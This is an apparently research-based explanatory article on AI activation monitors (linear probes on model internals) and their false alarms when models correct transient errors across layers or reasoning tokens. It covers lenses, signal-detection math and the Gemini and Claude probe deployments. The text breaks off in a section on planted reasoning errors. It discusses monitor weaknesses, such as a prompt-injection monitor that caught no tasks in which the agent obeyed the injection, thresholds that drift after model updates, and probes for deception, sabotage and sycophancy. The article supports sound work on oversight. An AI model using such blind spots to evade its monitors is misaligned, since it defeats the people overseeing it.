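# False alarms from AI activation monitors when models correct their own internal errors

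## Internal-state monitors, transient errors and kinds of false alarm

An activation monitor scores a language model's internal states while the model runs and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. AI companies use such monitors to catch harmful requests, and researchers test them on lies, sabotage and wrong answers. The scores describe intermediate results, which can be wrong even when the final output is correct. A model can favour a wrong answer halfway through its layers and still output the right one. It can also write a wrong sum in its reasoning and then give the correct total.

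A transient error is a wrong internal state or reasoning step that the model corrects before its final answer or action. A persistent error carries through to the answer or action. An alarm on a transient error can correctly detect the error and still be useless to the operator. Whether it counts as a false alarm depends on what the operator wants the monitor to find.

### From internal state to alarm

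Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that handles text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token the network starts with a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers, often a few dozen. A layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small feed-forward network then works on this one token's vector alone. Both parts add their output to the vector instead of replacing it:

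new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

The vector is therefore a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream. After the last layer, the network converts it into a score for every token in the vocabulary and uses those scores to pick the next token. The network adds this token to the text and repeats the process. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations. You can picture them as a grid, with layers running upwards, tokens running from left to right, and one vector in each cell.

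A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on these vectors to predict one property, such as whether an answer is wrong. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the vector h by a weight, adds everything up with a constant b, and squashes the total into a value between 0 and 1:

p(error) = σ(w·h + b)

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for wrong answers. They had models write out solutions to 100 maths problems, took the activation vector at the last token of each solution, and labelled the solution 1 if its final answer was wrong and 0 otherwise. They then fitted the monitor's weights with logistic regression. They repeated this at several layers and kept the one that predicted best, which for Llama-3.1-8B was the 16th of 32.

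In a toy example with a two-number vector h = (2, −1), weights (0.8, 0.5) and b = −0.6, the sum is 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.5, which σ turns into a score of 0.62. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) uses the rule of acting whenever the score exceeds a threshold τ, so this score raises an alarm at τ = 0.5 but not at τ = 0.7. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes an open-source tool in which a probe can either record a flag on a live request or stop the request, which on some serving software happens before the next token appears.

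Probes add little computation because the model already computes the activations they read. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a linear probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs a few hundred thousand arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate language model that reads the text. An earlier conference abstract, *Activation Monitoring*, reported that simple probes were competitive with text classifiers. Google now runs probes in its Gemini products to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The Anthropic system described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* uses a linear probe to screen conversations with Claude for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and sends suspicious ones to a larger classifier.

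Monitors for other targets are still at the research stage. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (*Telling FIBS*, 2026) trained probes to detect deception, and the best of them were slightly better at spotting sabotage than monitors that read only an agent's actions. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit From Original Model Computations?*, 2026) tested monitors for sycophancy and for prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in material the model reads). They also trained monitors on activations from reruns of the same conversations. These did almost as well as monitors with the original activations when the rerun changed only the formatting or added a note that the conversation was a replay, but clearly worse when it paraphrased the text. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a monitor tracks the particular computation that produced the behaviour,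 because much of the score may come from features that any run on the same wording would share.

### Errors that vanish across layers and across tokens

On the grid, a correction can happen in two directions. One is upwards, within one token's column, before the model has produced anything. Deng (2026), in *Wrong Before Right*, looked for this using pairs of short contexts that differ only in a word or phrase that reverses the answer, such as a negation. Deng applied the model's final output step to the unfinished vector at each layer (the "logit lens") and compared the scores of the two candidate answers. The middle layers often favoured the wrong answer, and late layers reversed this. All the models got at least 97% of the pairs right, so the outputs didn't reveal the earlier preference for the wrong answer. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) reports a similar case with arithmetic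 signs. In problems that a Qwen model answered correctly, the sign it eventually wrote scored lower than the alternative until 94% of the way through the network.

Models can also correct errors over successive tokens. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and an error in it can go uncorrected for hundreds of tokens. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted errors such as "3 + 4 = 6" in the working of several models. In one run, the planted error led to a conclusion of $20 in the working, but the model then gave the correct final answer, $18. It never acknowledged the mistake in its written reasoning. Because the researchers planted the error, this case shows that such recoveries are possible but gives little evidence of how often models recover from their own mistakes.

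A monitor that reads only the last layer will miss most transient errors of the first kind, and waiting for that layer delays the alarm by only a fraction of a second. Changing the layer doesn't remove errors of the second kind, because the wrong sum is already part of the text and the model has finished computing each of its tokens. Waiting for later tokens is also risky if the model is an agent with tools. If it runs a command based on the wrong sum, the error has reached an action and is persistent, whatever the model writes afterwards.

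### Mistaken and nonactionable alarms

An alarm is mistaken if the internal state it is meant to detect was not there. Kramár and colleagues test their probes on harmless questions that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain how hackers exploited a flaw in the software Apache Struts to breach the credit bureau Equifax in 2017. If a monitor for attack requests fires on this question, the alarm is mistaken. The probe they selected for most of their experiments fired on 6.7% of short questions of this type and 0.7% of ordinary short prompts.

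A nonactionable alarm correctly detects an internal state that needs no response. Phan and colleagues provide an especially clear example. They trained a linear probe to tell runs with a planted error from runs without one, using only runs that ended in the right answer. In all four models, the probe scored a random run with the error above a random clean run at least 99.6% of the time. An operator who connected this probe to an alarm would reliably learn that a wrong sum had entered the reasoning, but none of those runs would need fixing. The alarm would also come late, because the probe reads the tokens of the final answer.

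Mistaken and nonactionable alarms look the same from the outside, because a correct output follows both. Telling them apart takes independent evidence about the internal state. Deng's measurements show how easily the two can be confused. In a Llama model, the logit lens measured a mid-layer lean of 0.72 towards the wrong answer. When Deng transplanted the mid-layer vectors into a neutral context to see which answer they made the model produce, the lean was 0.023. Alarms from a monitor that relied on the lens would have looked nonactionable in this model, but most would probably have been mistaken. The two kinds also need different remedies, because a better probe for the same state reduces mistaken alarms but detects the state behind nonactionable ones more reliably.

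### How the target decides which alarms are false

A monitor that fires at "3 + 4 = 6" in the $18 run raises a true alarm if its target is a wrong step in the reasoning, but a false alarm if its target is a wrong final answer. Staying silent there would be a miss for the first target and correct for the second.

Either target can be sensible. Most operators care about the final answer or action, so from here on "false alarm" means any alarm that needed no response, whether mistaken or nonactionable. But the internal state itself is useful to some people. Deng found that compressing the model's late layers was three to seven times more likely to flip an answer to wrong if the answer had a large mid-layer lean. An engineer about to compress a model would want an alarm for every such answer, including those the intact model gets right.

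Researchers should choose a monitor's target before they see the results. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, argues that a claim about a monitor has no fixed meaning until the target is specified. The target may be a property of the input, a future behaviour, a property of the finished output or a causal state inside the model. Hollinsworth and colleagues target *knowing falsehoods*, statements that the model believes are false, rather than "deception", which involves intent. Under that definition, an alarm on a true statement is correct if the model believed the statement was false. If the model believed it was true, the alarm is false, even if the statement misled the user.

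The labels in the training data also determine what a probe learns to predict, sometimes unintentionally. If researchers label every step of a solution by whether the final answer was right, a probe trained on those labels learns to forecast the outcome. Its score at step 5 estimates the chance that the solution will reach the right answer, given the activations so far. If the model usually corrects a certain kind of slip, training on these labels lowers the error score for that kind of slip. Labels for the validity of each step don't have this effect. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) point out in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* that correct solutions can contain flawed steps.

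Subhnil and colleagues propose a target closer to what an operator needs, the step from which the model is unlikely to reach the right answer. To find it, they restart the model several times from each of many points in a failed solution and record how often it succeeds. The critical step is the first one from which the success rate stays at or below 10%. A transient error would never qualify, because the model still reaches the right answer after it. But none of the single probes they tested located the critical step better than a rule based only on the length of the solution. At the final step, their forecasting probe for an 8-billion-parameter model missed 81% of the failures that contain a critical step, because it rated those answers as more likely right than wrong.

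What a monitor can detect also depends on the layer it reads. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026) found that information about a specific misconception became readable at 28–53% of a model's depth, and information about whether the answer was correct only at 57–96%. The second range is uncertain because the correctness probes were barely more accurate than always guessing the more common label. Still, the result suggests that a monitor in the early or middle layers will detect a misconception more easily than a wrong answer.

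### Counting the outcomes

Once someone has fixed the target, every case falls into one of four cells.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **The event occurred** | Hit | Miss |
| **The event did not occur** | False alarm | Correct silence |

The detection rate is the share of real events that raise an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of cases without a real event that raise one. Neither depends on how common the event is. Precision, the share of alarms that point to a real event, depends on it heavily:

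precision = (base rate × detection rate) / (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)

The base rate is the share of all cases in which the event occurs. Suppose a hypothetical monitor with a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1% checks 10,000 requests. If 200 of them contain the event, it produces 180 hits and 98 false alarms, for a precision of 65%. If only 10 contain the event, the same monitor produces 9 hits and about 100 false alarms, and its precision falls to 8%.

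A month-long trial of Anthropic's system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives a rough idea of the proportions in real traffic. Cunningham and colleagues report that the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier and that the complete system flagged 0.05%, so fewer than one in a hundred of the probe's alarms were upheld. That is tolerable when an alarm only triggers a check that uses slightly more compute, but it would not be if each alarm blocked a user or alerted a person.

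All these rates also depend on the alarm unit, which is what one counts alarms over, such as a token, a request or a whole task. Gao calculates that if a harmless task offers ten independent chances for an alarm, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in the task is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

### Two overlapping distributions

Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s for radar and for experiments on perception, gives a way to picture where these rates come from. It represents the monitor's scores for non-events and real events as two overlapping bell curves, with the curve for real events further to the right. The distance between their means, in units of their common standard deviation, is called d′ ("d-prime") and measures how well the monitor separates events from non-events. The threshold, which the theory calls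 the criterion, is a vertical line that the operator can move left or right. Any score to the right of the line raises an alarm.

If the criterion stands k standard deviations above the mean of the non-events, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x, then

false-alarm rate = Φ(−k)

detection rate = Φ(d′ − k)

With d′ = 2, a criterion that allows 5% false alarms catches 64% of events, and one that allows 1% catches 37%. Moving the criterion reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so only a larger d′ can reduce both. The best criterion depends on how harmful each kind of error is and how common the events are.

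In practice, the criterion and d′ tend to change together. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, its biology safeguards diverted almost all biology questions to a less capable model, including many that were almost certainly harmless. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports an update that cut these diversions by about 85% in testing. The company says the boundary now lets more benign requests through, which is a shift in the criterion. It also retrained the classifier to distinguish benign from risky questions more finely, which is a gain in d′. Because both changed at once, the 85% figure does not show how much each contributed.

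Researchers usually summarise a monitor by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random real event above a random non-event, with ties counting half:

AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻)

Here S⁺ is the score of an event and S⁻ the score of a non-event. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect (*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, 2026). If the two sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, AUROC is Φ(d′/√2), so a d′ of 2 corresponds to 0.92. Because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, it is convenient for comparing monitors but a poor guide to how a monitor will perform in use.

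A probe's measured performance also depends on which cases are compared. On 200 new problems, Yuan and colleagues' probe for Qwen2.5-3B had an AUROC of 0.95, which would mean a d′ of about 2.4. When they compared right and wrong solutions to the *same* problem, the separation was only 0.55 standard deviations. That comparison used just 18 problems, but the drop is large, and I would guess that much of the first result comes from telling hard problems from easy ones. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* reports a similar pattern for early reasoning. Once the baseline included question difficulty, the hidden states added little across questions, though they still separated two answers to the same question. A probe that mostly detects difficulty will raise false alarms on hard problems that the model solves without trouble.

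Real scores do not follow the bell curves closely either. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified claims by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. Equal bell curves with that AUROC would give a detection rate of 79% at a 2% false-alarm rate, and 71% at 1%. The actual detection rates were 56.8% and 18.9%. Part of the gap may arise because the benchmark counts detections per run and false alarms per turn. But the steep fall in detection between the 2% and 1% false-alarm rates would be consistent with a small group of harmless turns having very high scores. Gao had a more extreme result. A prompt-injection monitor with an AUROC of 0.92 caught none of the 38 tasks in which the agent obeyed the injected instruction, at a threshold meant to allow false alarms in 5% of tasks.

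A threshold can also become outdated. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found that routine updates to a model shifted the false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold, while AUROC changed little. In the picture, both curves had moved along the axis while the criterion stayed in place.

Transient errors change the shape of the picture. If the target is a wrong final answer, every run with a transient error is a non-event, yet its internal state resembles that of a real event. The non-event curve then has two humps: a large one on the left for runs without any error, and a small one on the right, under or near the curve for persistent errors. If q is the share of non-events that contain a transient error, then

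false-alarm rate = (1 − q) × rate for clean runs + q × rate for transient errors

Of the made-up monitor's 10,000 requests, 200 end in a wrong answer. If 5% of the other 9,800 contain a transient error, and the monitor scores transient and persistent errors alike, the 490 transient errors add 441 alarms to about 93 from clean runs. The false-alarm rate rises from 1% to 5.4%, and precision drops from 65% to 25%, but AUROC falls only from 0.995 to 0.970. A stricter threshold helps little because it removes hits and nonactionable alarms in the same proportion. Even if the operator gives up nearly half of the detections, precision reaches only 29%, the share of persistent errors among all errors (200 out of 690).

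The example's worst-case assumption, that the two kinds of error get identical scores, may be too pessimistic. Phan and colleagues found that activations differed between runs in which the model recovered from a planted error and runs in which it did not, although both contained the same kind of corrupted reasoning. If the same is true of errors that models make on their own, a probe trained with the right labels could separate the second hump from the real events.

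## How often later layers correct a wrong intermediate answer

The size of the second hump depends on how often a model favours a wrong answer partway through its layers and then drops it. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) found in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* that later layers replace roughly 60–80% of a model's earliest guesses, but most of the discarded guesses are words like "the". There is less evidence about errors that a safety monitor might flag, and the results vary a lot with the model, the task and the method of reading an unfinished prediction.

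### Reading an unfinished prediction

Each layer adds to a running sum, so the vector at any layer has the same length as the final one, and the model's output step can process it. For the vector h at some layer, the finished computation is

final scores = W · Norm(h + all later updates)

Norm rescales the vector, and W is a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, leaves out the later updates:

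logit lens scores = W · Norm(h)

The logit lens needs no training and gives a complete ranking of next tokens at every layer, but it assumes that the later layers add nothing, so its reading can be badly off when they add a lot. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared the average probability of each token under the logit lens with its average probability in the model's real output. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two distributions differed by 4 to 5 bits. For comparison, the outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differed by 0.0068 bits. With two other models, the logit lens often just returned the last token the model had read in more than half the layers.

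The same researchers proposed the tuned lens, which first translates the vector into the form that the output step expects:

tuned lens scores = W · Norm(Ah + b)

They fit the matrix A and the constant vector b separately for each layer, by minimising the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's final distribution and the lens's distribution. This divergence is zero when the two match, and it grows when the lens gives little probability to tokens that the final output favours. Because the training target is the model's own output rather than the true answer, training doesn't reward the lens for learning facts that the model hasn't computed. The resulting lens was much less biased. In a causal check, removing the directions in the vector that mattered most to the lens also tended to change the model's output most (a rank correlation of 0.89 at one layer of Pythia 410M). *Can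 you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* uses a newer related method, the Jacobian lens (2026), which replaces A with an estimate of how changes in h would affect the final vector.

The tuned lens can hide corrected errors because it is trained to predict the model's final output from intermediate layers. If late layers reliably reverse a certain mid-layer lean, the lens can learn the reversal and show the right answer at a layer that still leans towards the wrong one. In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) chose the logit lens for a related reason, as they wanted to know how close each layer was to a readable answer rather than what the vector would become after more processing.

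A third method, Patchscopes, doesn't use a lens. It transplants the vector into a neutral prompt, as Deng did to check the lens. If the neutral run produces the wrong answer, the vector carried something that could cause that answer. The later layers can't use the original prompt to correct it, because the neutral run doesn't include that prompt.

The lenses and the transplants often disagree. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared them on 8,864 reasoning steps from three models. At middle layers they agreed on 75.6% of the steps. In nearly all the others, the transplant recovered the correct answer from the vector and the logit lens did not, so the lens made the middle layers look more wrong than they were. It also did so in Deng's Llama result, where the lens showed a clear lean and the transplant showed almost none.

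A wrong lens reading does not necessarily reflect a wrong belief, even in the loose sense in which a model has beliefs. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that the lens shows what information is present at a layer, and that the model may rely on information that never reaches the top of the lens's ranking. Belrose and colleagues object more formally that a rational forecaster's probabilities should not drift in a direction an observer can predict, because the observer could make money by betting on the drift. Logit-lens readings do drift predictably, since the lens underrates certain tokens at every layer until the end. It is therefore hard to treat the sequence of readings as a model revising its beliefs in response to evidence.

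### A mid-layer lean towards the wrong answer

Deng provides the most direct evidence that models can be wrong internally before they are right. The main test set has 278 pairs of contexts: 200 in which a changed value reverses the answer, 48 with an explicit negation and 30 about permission. To see how the measure works, take an invented pair, "Visitors may enter" and "Visitors may not enter", with the candidate answers "allowed" and "forbidden". At each layer, Deng subtracts the logit-lens score of one candidate from that of the other, and then subtracts the result for the second context from the result for the first:

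margin = score("allowed") − score("forbidden")

difference = margin in context 1 − margin in context 2

If the model ends up right in both contexts, the final difference is positive. The subtraction removes any constant bias toward one word. For example, if the lens scores "allowed" three points too high in both contexts, those points cancel.

Now suppose that at a middle layer the margin is +2 in the first context and +3 in the second. The difference is −1, so the layer supports "allowed" more strongly when visitors may *not* enter. Deng calls the most negative difference between 25% and 90% of the model's depth the "wrong-dip". A dip means that the layer responds to the "not" in the wrong direction. In this example the layer still ranks the correct answer first in one of the two contexts, so a monitor that looked at only one context might not detect the error.

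Deng measured the dip in 17 models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. A tuned lens trained on the same kind of pairs shrank the dip, while one trained on general text restored it. Deng concludes that the first lens had learned the correction, which is plausible, but the second lens could instead fit these unusual prompts less well. The transplants are better evidence. In the Qwen2.5 models, transplanting mid-layer vectors into the neutral run pushed it towards the wrong answer. Deng uses this causal version of the measure for all comparisons between families.

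The size of the dip varied widely. On the negation pairs it averaged 0.16 in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 0.05 in Llama-3-8B. On 200 further pairs that tested who did what to whom, it rose to 0.47 and 0.29. Training also mattered. Deng compared base models, which have learned only to predict text, with versions that their developers had trained further to follow instructions:

| Model | Change in the causal dip after instruction training |
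|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +0.007 (not significant) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +0.013 (not significant) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.140 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.138 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +0.169 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +0.182 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.058 |
| Llama-3-8B | −0.028 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.031 (not significant) |

Within Qwen2.5, the effect appears at 3 billion parameters and is largest at 32 billion. Llama-3-8B shows the opposite pattern, and the next generation of Qwen may too, so bigger, better-aligned models don't necessarily make more transient errors. How a model is trained seems to matter at least as much as its size.

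If late layers correct these answers, weakening those layers should bring the errors back. When Deng switched off the contribution of the last 15% of layers in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, accuracy on the negation pairs fell only from 98% to 95%. As the correction account predicts, 11% of the third of pairs with the largest dips flipped to the wrong answer, while none of the third with the smallest dips did. For the role pairs, the figures were 29.3% and 3.4%. These results support the account, but they also show that most corrections on these tasks don't depend on the last few layers. In the 32-billion-parameter models, the logit lens last favored the wrong answer at 55–59% of depth on average. A monitor that reads a layer at 70% of depth would probably come too late to detect many of these errors.

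The experiment does not provide a rate that an operator could use. Deng reports the average depth of the dip, and the closest figure to a frequency is a "late-binding rate" of 13–19% in the 32-billion-parameter models, with no stated cut-off for "late". The dip is also measured as a maximum over many layers, so random variation alone would produce some dip in almost any pair. All the core results come from short, artificial contexts with one-word answers. When Deng tested 96 natural-language pairs and let the models answer freely, the link between dips and failures was no longer statistically significant, though it returned when the models chose between full answer phrases.

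*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* shows the same problem with sign errors in mathematics. At half depth in the Qwen model, the sign the model went on to write trailed the alternative by a median of 4.2 points when the written sign was correct, and led by 1.9 points when it was wrong. The middle layers therefore favored the wrong sign in both groups, and somewhat more strongly in the problems the model got right. An alarm based on that preference would have been useless for predicting wrong answers. In Microsoft's Phi-4, the written sign was already ahead at half depth in both groups, so the same alarm would have made more sense.

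### Most early guesses are placeholders

Gupta and colleagues studied ordinary text prediction instead of errors. They cut Wikipedia passages at random points, gave the beginnings to four models with up to 8 billion parameters, and used the tuned lens to find the top-ranked next token at each layer. Their "decision flip rate" is the share of cases in which that token differs from the model's final choice:

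flip rate at layer ℓ = share of cases where top token at ℓ ≠ top token at the last layer

In Pythia-6.9B, about 80% of first-layer guesses that were among the ten most common tokens had changed by the final layer, as had nearly all first-layer guesses outside the thousand most common tokens. The share of guesses that later changed fell steadily with layer depth.

The ten most common tokens made up more than 75% of Pythia's first-layer guesses but only about a third of its final ones. A first-layer vector holds very little information about the context, so the best guess is a common word. When later layers replace "the" with "parliament", they are adding information that the first layer lacked. There is no reason for a probe for deception, dangerous requests or wrong answers to fire on "the", so we can learn almost nothing about false alarms from these replacements.

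Gupta and colleagues tested whether the common words among the early layers' top guesses came from the lens itself, since it is trained to match output distributions in which common words dominate. They trained a lens in which the word "the" had a thousandth of its normal influence, and "the" was still the second most frequent top guess in early layers. The plain logit lens put mostly rare tokens at the top, which the researchers attribute to its known failures in early layers. Flips counted with the logit lens would therefore be changes from near-random tokens.

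The researchers also looked at tasks with a fixed set of answers, which are closer to what a monitor might check. On multiple-choice questions, the first half of the network moved the labels A, B, C and D to the top of the ranking. In the second half, the model kept switching between them, with some preference for A in the middle layers. On film reviews, "positive" ranked highest on average until the last layer. A monitor that compared these intermediate labels with the correct ones would find a "corrected error" in many negative reviews, although the model may only have been defaulting to "positive".

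A transplant experiment supports this two-stage account. When Gupta and colleagues copied an early vector from a review into a multiple-choice run, the model still answered with a letter, but a late vector made it answer "positive" or "negative". The early vector had done little to commit the model to an answer. The layer at which the output changed matched the tuned lens's prediction in three of the models, but not in Llama-3-8B.

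Default answers also appear with other methods. *Listening to the Wise Few* (2024) examined which option each attention head favoured in a 28-layer reasoning model. At the first layer, all 28 heads favoured A, whatever the right answer was. By about 43% of depth, up to 25 of the 28 favoured the option "I don't know", whether or not the model went on to answer correctly. Agreement among the heads separated right answers from wrong ones only in the last third of the layers.

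A flip rate also hides the direction of change. To separate repairs from damage, Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, counted two kinds of change between neighbouring layers:

fix rate = share of tokens that are wrong at layer ℓ and right at layer ℓ + 1

break rate = share of tokens that are right at layer ℓ and wrong at layer ℓ + 1

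A masked diffusion model fills in a text full of blanks over repeated passes, each of which runs through a stack of layers. In later layers, the fix rate rose more than the break rate, so those layers corrected more predictions than they spoiled.

Counting fixes and breaks separately is useful because accuracy shows only the difference between them. A layer that fixes 2% of tokens and breaks none raises accuracy by two points, and so does one that fixes 12% and breaks 10%. The second would be much harder to monitor. The result is weak evidence about real errors, though, because Zhong and colleagues used ten maths problems and counted a token as right if it matched the model's own finished text. The model solved only 70% of the problems, so tokens leading to a wrong solution could count as right. This definition also makes it almost inevitable that fixes outnumber breaks overall. Fixes minus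 breaks, summed over all layers, equals the last layer's accuracy minus the first layer's, and the last layer is bound to agree better with the text because it helps to produce it.

### Right answers that later layers lose

In the cases so far, later layers improve the answer. They can also make it worse, and then a monitor that reads the later layers will detect the error late, while one that reads the middle layers may miss it.

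Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave 11 models classification tasks whose worked examples had deliberately wrong labels. Accuracy, measured at each layer with the logit lens, at first rose much as it did with correct labels. After a "critical layer", the two diverged, and accuracy with wrong labels declined. In GPT-J, a 28-layer model from 2021, average accuracy over 14 tasks was 37.4% for the full model and 47.7% when the researchers removed every layer after the 16th. Two other models gained much less, 2.7 and 0.9 points. With correct labels, the same cut lowered GPT-J's accuracy by about 1.5 points.

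Halawi and colleagues traced part of the effect to late attention heads that attend to the earlier false labels and copy them. Removing five of these heads closed 39% of the accuracy gap between prompts with correct and incorrect examples. Belrose and colleagues later used the tuned lens to find the same pattern in models that the logit lens could not read, so the pattern is unlikely to be an artifact of the logit lens.

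Since then, researchers have reported similar losses in many settings, but the evidence is uneven. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) used examples that all had the same label, such as "cat", followed by a description of a dog. In Llama-3.2-1B, logit-lens accuracy was about 100% at layers 9 to 11 and 0% by layer 14. Transplanting attention activations from matching runs with better labels recovered 89% of the loss, so the labels clearly caused the failure. It is less clear whether the middle layers held the right answer. The test counted only dog descriptions, and accuracy at those layers was also near 100% in the comparison runs, which ended at 49%. A lens that favoured "dog" at layers 9 to 11 regardless of the description would give the same numbers. Comparing the two conditions, which Liu argues controls for lens bias, controls only for bias in the difference between them.

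*TRACE* (2026) shows a question from the benchmark TruthfulQA on which all 15 tested models favoured the truthful answer at some layer but a false one at the end. In two of the models, the truthful answer peaked at layer 3, where lens readings are not very reliable. With dozens of layers and only a few candidate answers, the truthful answer will also rank first at some layer fairly often by chance. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of character counting, reports more specifically that the feed-forward network in the last layer removed about 7.5% of the probability from the correct count.

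Some apparent losses of accuracy in later layers are only changes of format. Curth and colleagues asked models to work out family relationships from short stories. On the hardest stories, Phi-4-Reasoning reached up to 50% accuracy at intermediate layers but 10% at the last. The last layer's top token was often a blank line like those on worksheets, probably because the developers had trained the model to expect a chat format that the test didn't use. The later layers may therefore not have changed the model's answer about the relationship.

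The pattern is also not universal. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) looked for it in sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's false claim. In Llama-3.1-70B, the largest model tested, the signal that separated sycophantic from other answers kept growing until the last layer, with no earlier peak for later layers to override.

These results rule out a simple preference for early or late layers, and they suggest that a late change of answer is weak evidence of an error. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) measured the correlation between wrong answers and how late the prediction settled, over several models and datasets. Wrong answers settled later in 97% of the comparisons, but 80% of the correlations were below 0.3. The direction of the change may be more informative. *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong* (2026) tested models that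 read both images and text by giving them captions that contradicted the picture. In 89% of the cases where the models answered correctly, their late layers moved towards the visual evidence or held steady, whereas in failures they usually moved towards the misleading text.

### Measuring the transient share for one monitor

None of these rates can stand in for a monitor's false-alarm rate. A flip rate counts changes in the top token, whether or not the monitor would react to them and whether or not the final answer is right. With a flip rate of 80%, the false-alarm rate could still be zero, if every discarded guess was a common word. An operator therefore has to measure corrected errors with the monitor that will be in use, and the experiment is fairly simple:

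1. Run the model on a sample of realistic tasks with the alarm disconnected, so that it can't interrupt a correction. Record the monitor's score at every layer, at the token where the model gives its answer. Earlier tokens would mix in errors that the model corrects later in its written reasoning.
2. Set a threshold for each layer on separate data. Scores from different layers rarely share a scale, so a reasonable choice is the threshold at which each layer fires on, say, 1% of runs that are known to be clean.
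3. Label each final answer as right or wrong without looking at the scores.
4. For each layer, count the threshold crossings and how many of them end in a correct answer.

The two quantities to report have the same numerator:

transient share = crossings that end in a correct answer / all crossings

false-alarm rate = crossings that end in a correct answer / all correct answers

*Paths Not Taken* (2025), a study of factual questions in several languages, contains counts that show how far apart these can be. The researchers checked whether the top token at an intermediate layer matched the correct answer in English, and then whether the final answer was correct:

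| | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Intermediate reading right** | 279 | 225 |
| **Intermediate reading wrong** | 229 | 1,652 |

A monitor that raised an alarm at every wrong intermediate reading would raise 1,881 alarms, of which 229 would end in a correct answer, a transient share of 12%. Only 508 final answers were right, so those 229 alarms give a false-alarm rate of 45%. The transient share is low only because the model got 79% of the questions wrong. If the monitor had the same detection and false-alarm rates on a better model that got 5% of questions wrong, 91% of its alarms would end in a correct answer.

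In the 229 cases, a reading counted as wrong whenever the top token was not the English answer, even if it was a common word or the right answer in another language. More generally, step 4 counts mistaken alarms and corrected errors together. To separate them, the operator can transplant the vectors from a random sample of the crossings that ended well into a neutral prompt. If the neutral run gives the wrong answer, the error was probably real and the alarm nonactionable. Otherwise, the alarm was more likely mistaken.

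The way the score changes across layers also gives a hint, and checking it takes less work. If the model corrects an error, the score should rise above the threshold and then fall. A score that stays high through the last layer, even though the final answer is correct, suggests that the probe is faulty or that it keeps detecting the error after the model has corrected it. An alarm rule based on this pattern combines scores across layers. It needs to be tested on new data, because it will look better than it really is on the runs used to choose it.

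The sample has to contain many crossings. If 10 of a layer's 40 crossings end in a correct answer, the estimated transient share is 25%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 14% to 40%. Operators should also repeat the measurement whenever the model changes, even if its accuracy does not. Deng fine-tuned a small Qwen model in two ways, and both versions scored 100% on the test questions. Ordinary training on correct answers raised the causal dip from 0.129 to 0.360. Adding a penalty for wrong mid-layer leanings cut it to 0.043.

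## How often models correct errors later in their reasoning

Models recover from most of the simple errors that researchers plant in their written reasoning, but from only about one in ten of the wrong conclusions the models reach on their own. Many published figures on self-correction come from planted errors, so they make nonactionable alarms look more common than they probably are in actual use. There is much less evidence about small slips that a model repairs before reaching a conclusion.

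### Planted errors and natural errors

Phan and colleagues, who planted the "3 + 4 = 6" error, ran the same test on two whole benchmarks, GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH500 (harder problems). GPT-5 wrote one arithmetic error for each problem. The researchers placed it at the start of the model's working and let the model continue. They tested Qwen3-4B and three "R1" models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. DeepSeek made those three by training smaller models on the output of its reasoning model R1.

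On GSM8K, the R1 models gave the correct final answer in 55–78% of cases even though their written reasoning kept the error and reached a wrong conclusion because of it. They corrected the error in their written reasoning in fewer than 6% of cases. Qwen3-4B corrected 42.7% of the errors in its written reasoning and another 20.1% only in the final answer.

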